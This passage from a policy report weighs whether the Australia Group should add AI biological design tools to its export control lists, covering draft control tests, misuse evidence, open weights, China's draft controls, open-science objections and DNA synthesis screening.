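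A control based on training data would address the concern more directly, but its reach would depend on which data it specified. If it covered models trained on data from any listed pathogen, it would include most general genome models, because their training sets are likely to contain listed bacteria. Restricting it to listed viruses would exclude Evo 2 as released but could cover a version that someone had trained further on viral genomes. Officials could not easily confirm what a model was trained on from its weights, so they would depend on the developer's records. It is also uncertain which data matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues expect measurements of what a virus does to be especially important, but acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

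A capability test would address the risk directly, but there is no agreed test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, finds no standard capability thresholds for developers to use. Proving that a design works could require making a dangerous agent, so INHR/CNAS recommend safe substitute experiments. Governments would also need staff to run or check the tests. Brockmann and Héau report that most licensing authorities' resources have not kept up with their existing work, and that technology is often particularly hard to classify.

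Treating model weights as "technology" would require the least new text, perhaps only a note that the term includes them. But general protein models would still not meet the "necessary" test, and the exemption for basic scientific research would cover many university models.

Controlling data avoids the need to judge each model, although some data would have to be shared freely in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a major outbreak. Catch-all controls are even easier to draft. The US letter to Anthropic shows how far a government can extend such a power. It rested partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person worldwide.

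If members wanted an entry, the most defensible version would probably combine two of these tests, covering closed weights that were trained on specified data about listed viruses and have been shown to predict or design dangerous traits. The data test would mean that most developers did not have to pay for capability testing, and many vaccine models would be exempt under the capability test. Such an entry would cover very few of the tools biologists now use, and it could not take effect until governments had agreed on the capability test.

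## Whether the controls could work, and the objections from open science

When deciding whether to list biological design tools, Australia Group members would weigh the four factors they apply to any addition. The evidence on past use and potential for misuse is enough to justify discussing at least a few tools. The case is much weaker on the other two factors, which are whether a control would hinder proliferation and whether governments could enforce it.

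### Past use and potential for misuse

No weapons programme or terrorist group is publicly known to have used a biological design tool. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed it in the laboratory. The nearest result involves viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes modelled on one such virus, and tests produced 16 viable viruses with substantially new sequences. A virus that could harm people on a large scale would also need traits such as transmissibility and the ability to evade immunity, and a new sequence is not evidence of those traits.

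The most systematic expert rating is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. They rated about 23% of these, or 13 tools, as having high misuse potential, which is few enough for Australia Group members to examine one by one.

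Turning a design into a working organism takes laboratory skill. The review describes a randomized study of 153 people in which access to general-purpose chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to virus research. Chatbots helped much more with computer-based work. In a 2026 study, novices who used them were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks as novices with only the internet. Neither study tested design tools, but together they suggest that the physical work is the larger obstacle. The review also cites a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate this obstacle.

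AI agents may make the design tools easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that agents could choose a suitable tool for an untrained user, help to operate it and interpret the output.

Export controls are aimed largely at states and organised buyers, who already employ skilled people. According to the review, such actors would probably gain less from AI in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore less reassuring about a state programme than about a lone novice.

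Some researchers doubt the overall evidence of risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in their methods. Its authors include staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, which release open-weight models. The paper predates the work on bacterial viruses, but its complaint about measurement still applies. A more recent forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, argues that basic measurements of what biological models can do are still missing. Members would therefore have to judge the potential for misuse largely on expert opinion.

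### Whether licences would slow the spread

A licence requirement hinders proliferation only if buyers cannot get the same capability without a licence. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers published weights for about 23% of them, code to run the model for 58% and training data for 46%. Only 3.8% are available solely through a programming interface that the developer controls. Weights are more useful to a foreign user than code or data, but a competent laboratory could often use the code and data to train its own version.

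In the Global Risk Index, eight of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5%) were fully open. The Group's public-domain exemption would probably cover all eight, leaving at most five that a licence requirement could affect. The index also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, which suggests that developers had not been restricting access to riskier tools more tightly.

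Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of models, and more than half of those were large general-purpose language models. An older figure, that only 3% of 375 biological tools have safeguards, appears to come from Epoch AI's 2024 survey. The share has hardly changed, although the surveys are not strictly comparable because the newer one includes more kinds of model. Sentinel Bio funded both surveys.

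Training a biological model also costs little compared with training general-purpose AI. Where estimates exist, training compute ranges from about 10¹⁷ operations, which takes roughly a day on one AI chip, to about 10²⁴, which costs several million dollars. Many developers avoid most of that cost by adapting an existing model. Epoch AI counted 253 such adaptations, 58 of them built on ESM-2, a family of protein models whose weights Meta published in 2022. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does.

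The United States and China together produced most of the models whose origin Epoch AI could establish. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, all members of the Group, come next. At least 34 of the 76 countries in the Global Risk Index must be outside the Group, which has only 42 member states. Most of these non-members probably contributed only a few tools each, so China matters most among them.

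AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how long withholding a model can delay others from reproducing it. Google DeepMind published a description of it in May 2024 without code or weights. By early 2025 the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance, and a group at MIT, had released models of similar design with downloadable weights. A licence requirement would probably have delayed access to such a model by less than a year. But these developers could work from a published account of the method, and a model that its owner never described would take longer to copy.

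### China's draft export controls

China's own export controls might have filled part of this gap. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 entries to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

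The ministries' notice, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), describes the AI items as covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and does not mention biological models. One item would ban the export of core large models trained on important and sensitive national data, which might include some biological data. But the draft exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so a Chinese laboratory could continue to publish the weights of a design tool for anyone to download.

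The draft separately lists five biomedicine items, which concern cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and disease-causing microbes. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, describes the microbe technology as "pathogen gain-of-function platforms", which are used to give a pathogen new or stronger traits. China would ban the export of this technology outright. The commerce ministry justified the ban on grounds of human health and national biosecurity, according to Eastmoney's *对于拟增列的生物医药技术主要有哪些考虑？* (2026). An industry analyst quoted by Zou (2026), in *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规，跨境交易安全边界如何定？*, says the pathogen items are mainly about the spread of high-risk technology, while the other biomedicine items are about protecting Chinese industry.

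The comment period ended on 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad or license them for use there. The draft does little about design tools, but it shows that Beijing accepts biosecurity as a reason to control technology. That could give the Group something to discuss with China. Brockmann lists China among the countries the Group approached for bilateral talks in 2012–13.

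### Enforcing a control on files

A customs officer can measure a fermenter at the border, but model weights leave through an ordinary internet connection. A licensing authority would therefore depend on developers' records, audits and tip-offs, and would usually learn of a violation after the transfer, if at all.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes that after an open release "every safeguard discussed here becomes unenforceable", because monitoring and revocation both assume that the developer still controls the model. Much the same applies to a copy sent under licence. A government can forbid the recipient to pass it on, but it cannot count copies on a foreign server the way an inspector counts machines in a factory. Developers could embed a hidden mark in the weights to help trace a leak, though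 further training can weaken such marks.

Universities would do most of the compliance work, since they produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. Of the 865 models for which Epoch AI could identify the developers, 249 came from organisations in more than one country. Partners in these international projects exchange weights repeatedly before publication, when the public-domain exemption does not yet apply. The university would have to decide whether each new version needed a licence, and compliance staff used to questions about equipment and samples would struggle to judge what a model can do.

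A narrow entry would ease this burden, especially if its first test were whether the developer had trained the model on specified data about listed viruses. Researchers can answer that without special expertise. In Epoch AI's survey, 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. That count is only a rough guide, because GISAID includes some unlisted viruses and other databases contain listed ones, but the test would probably pick out dozens of models rather than hundreds.

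### The speed of the Group

Brockmann reports that outside observers often call export control regimes too slow for emerging technology because they meet at most twice a year, decide by consensus and lack high-level political support. But he finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four multilateral regimes in agreeing on changes to its lists.

Members can take longer to put a decision into national law than to reach it, and Britain has taken more than a year over the Group's 2025 changes. Design tools are developing faster than that, with almost as many biological AI tools released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. If members set a technical threshold at their mid-2027 plenary, it could be out of date before the slower governments enacted it, and correcting it would require another consensus decision.

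Brockmann says this is partly why many states prefer outreach and catch-all controls. States also need time to establish whether buyers could get the technology elsewhere. Brockmann recommends that the Group give more attention in its guidelines to intangible-transfer controls that do not depend on a list. Such controls would suit cases where a company is negotiating to install a private copy of its model in a foreign laboratory, but they would do almost nothing about anonymous downloads.

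### Objections from open science

Even researchers who want restrictions accept much of the case for openness. Bloomfield and colleagues write that sharing biological data openly speeds up discovery, helps scientists work together and "promotes reproducibility in research". Scientists make the same argument about models. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter objecting that others could not properly test or build on the work. Google DeepMind released the code six months later.

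Openness also helps outsiders to find dangers. An outside team showed how far someone could undo the exclusion of human viruses from Evo 2's training data. Because the weights were public, the team could train the model further on 110 human-infecting viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Supporters of controls can reply that hosted access is enough for referees to check a model's published results. That reply is weaker for safety testing of this kind, which requires the weights.

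A second worry is that controls could hinder medical research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Predicting immune escape is also among the abilities that biosecurity specialists fear most, so a capability test cannot distinguish models used for vaccine design from dangerous ones. Licensing can distinguish between users, and governments could issue general licences for trusted laboratories. But waiting weeks for a licence would do real harm in an epidemic, so a list entry would need an outbreak exemption like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data.

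Universities also fear needing licences for their own foreign students. That burden would come from the American "deemed export" rule, not from the Group, which counts something as an export only if it leaves the country. The US government could exempt students from the new entry, and other members would not need to.

Researchers in poorer countries would be harder to protect, because they rely on free models that they could not afford to train. Hosted access would give them the results without the weights, but it would leave them dependent on a foreign provider and its government. The US order that shut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how suddenly such access can end.

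Developing states also have a legal argument. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. The Group answers that Article III forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. The Group's guidelines also commit members not to impede trade or cooperation that could not contribute to such weapons. An entry limited to a few tools would be fairly easy to defend on that basis, but the political complaint that a self-selected club decides who may have the technology would remain.

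Recent talks on the convention suggest it will not settle the matter soon. At the opening of a session in August 2026, the chair cited reports of AI-designed viruses as a reason to hurry. CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), a daily account of the meeting, records that delegations then reopened text already agreed informally. They disagreed over who should pay into a fund for scientific cooperation, and India asked that any verification arrangements apply to all parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner".

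In the United States, a control on publishing models would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case about encryption software, an appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected speech and that the export licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security could justify regulating it. It is less clear whether model weights are protected, because people do not use them to communicate ideas to one another. Requiring a licence for a private sale abroad would raise far fewer difficulties than forbidding a scientist to post a model online. Members could avoid most of the problem by keeping the public-domain exemption, but open-weight models would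 then remain uncontrolled.

Many scientists in the field accept some limits short of export control. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. In 2024 David Baker and other protein designers published voluntary commitments. They judged that the benefits of their current tools far outweighed the potential harm, and promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting a small amount of data would make it safer to release models openly, because fewer people could retrain them for dangerous purposes.

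### Managed access, data limits and DNA screening

With managed access, a developer decides who may use a model, records what they do and can revoke their access. This covers domestic users, whom export licensing generally does not cover. But managed access is voluntary unless a law requires it, and a developer may not recognise a front company. Licensing officials can draw on intelligence and on licence refusals by other Australia Group members, and they can prosecute a company that ignores their decisions.

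Limits on data apply before anyone has trained a model. Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computing environments that would release only checked results and would keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data inside. Health researchers in England and the United States already work with patient records in a similar way, although not to train very large models. Data already in public databases would remain available. Export controls could support these limits by requiring a licence to send a restricted dataset abroad.

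Unlike all of these measures, DNA synthesis screening does not depend on which model produced a design or where its developer is based, because the supplier checks the sequence that a customer orders. But researchers found that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software did not reliably detect, although revised software performed substantially better. Suppliers also cannot screen DNA that a government or laboratory makes on its own machine.

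The Group already has some control over nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers through item 10, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls for tamper-resistant screening inside them. Members could make built-in screening a condition of the export licence without defining a biological design tool.
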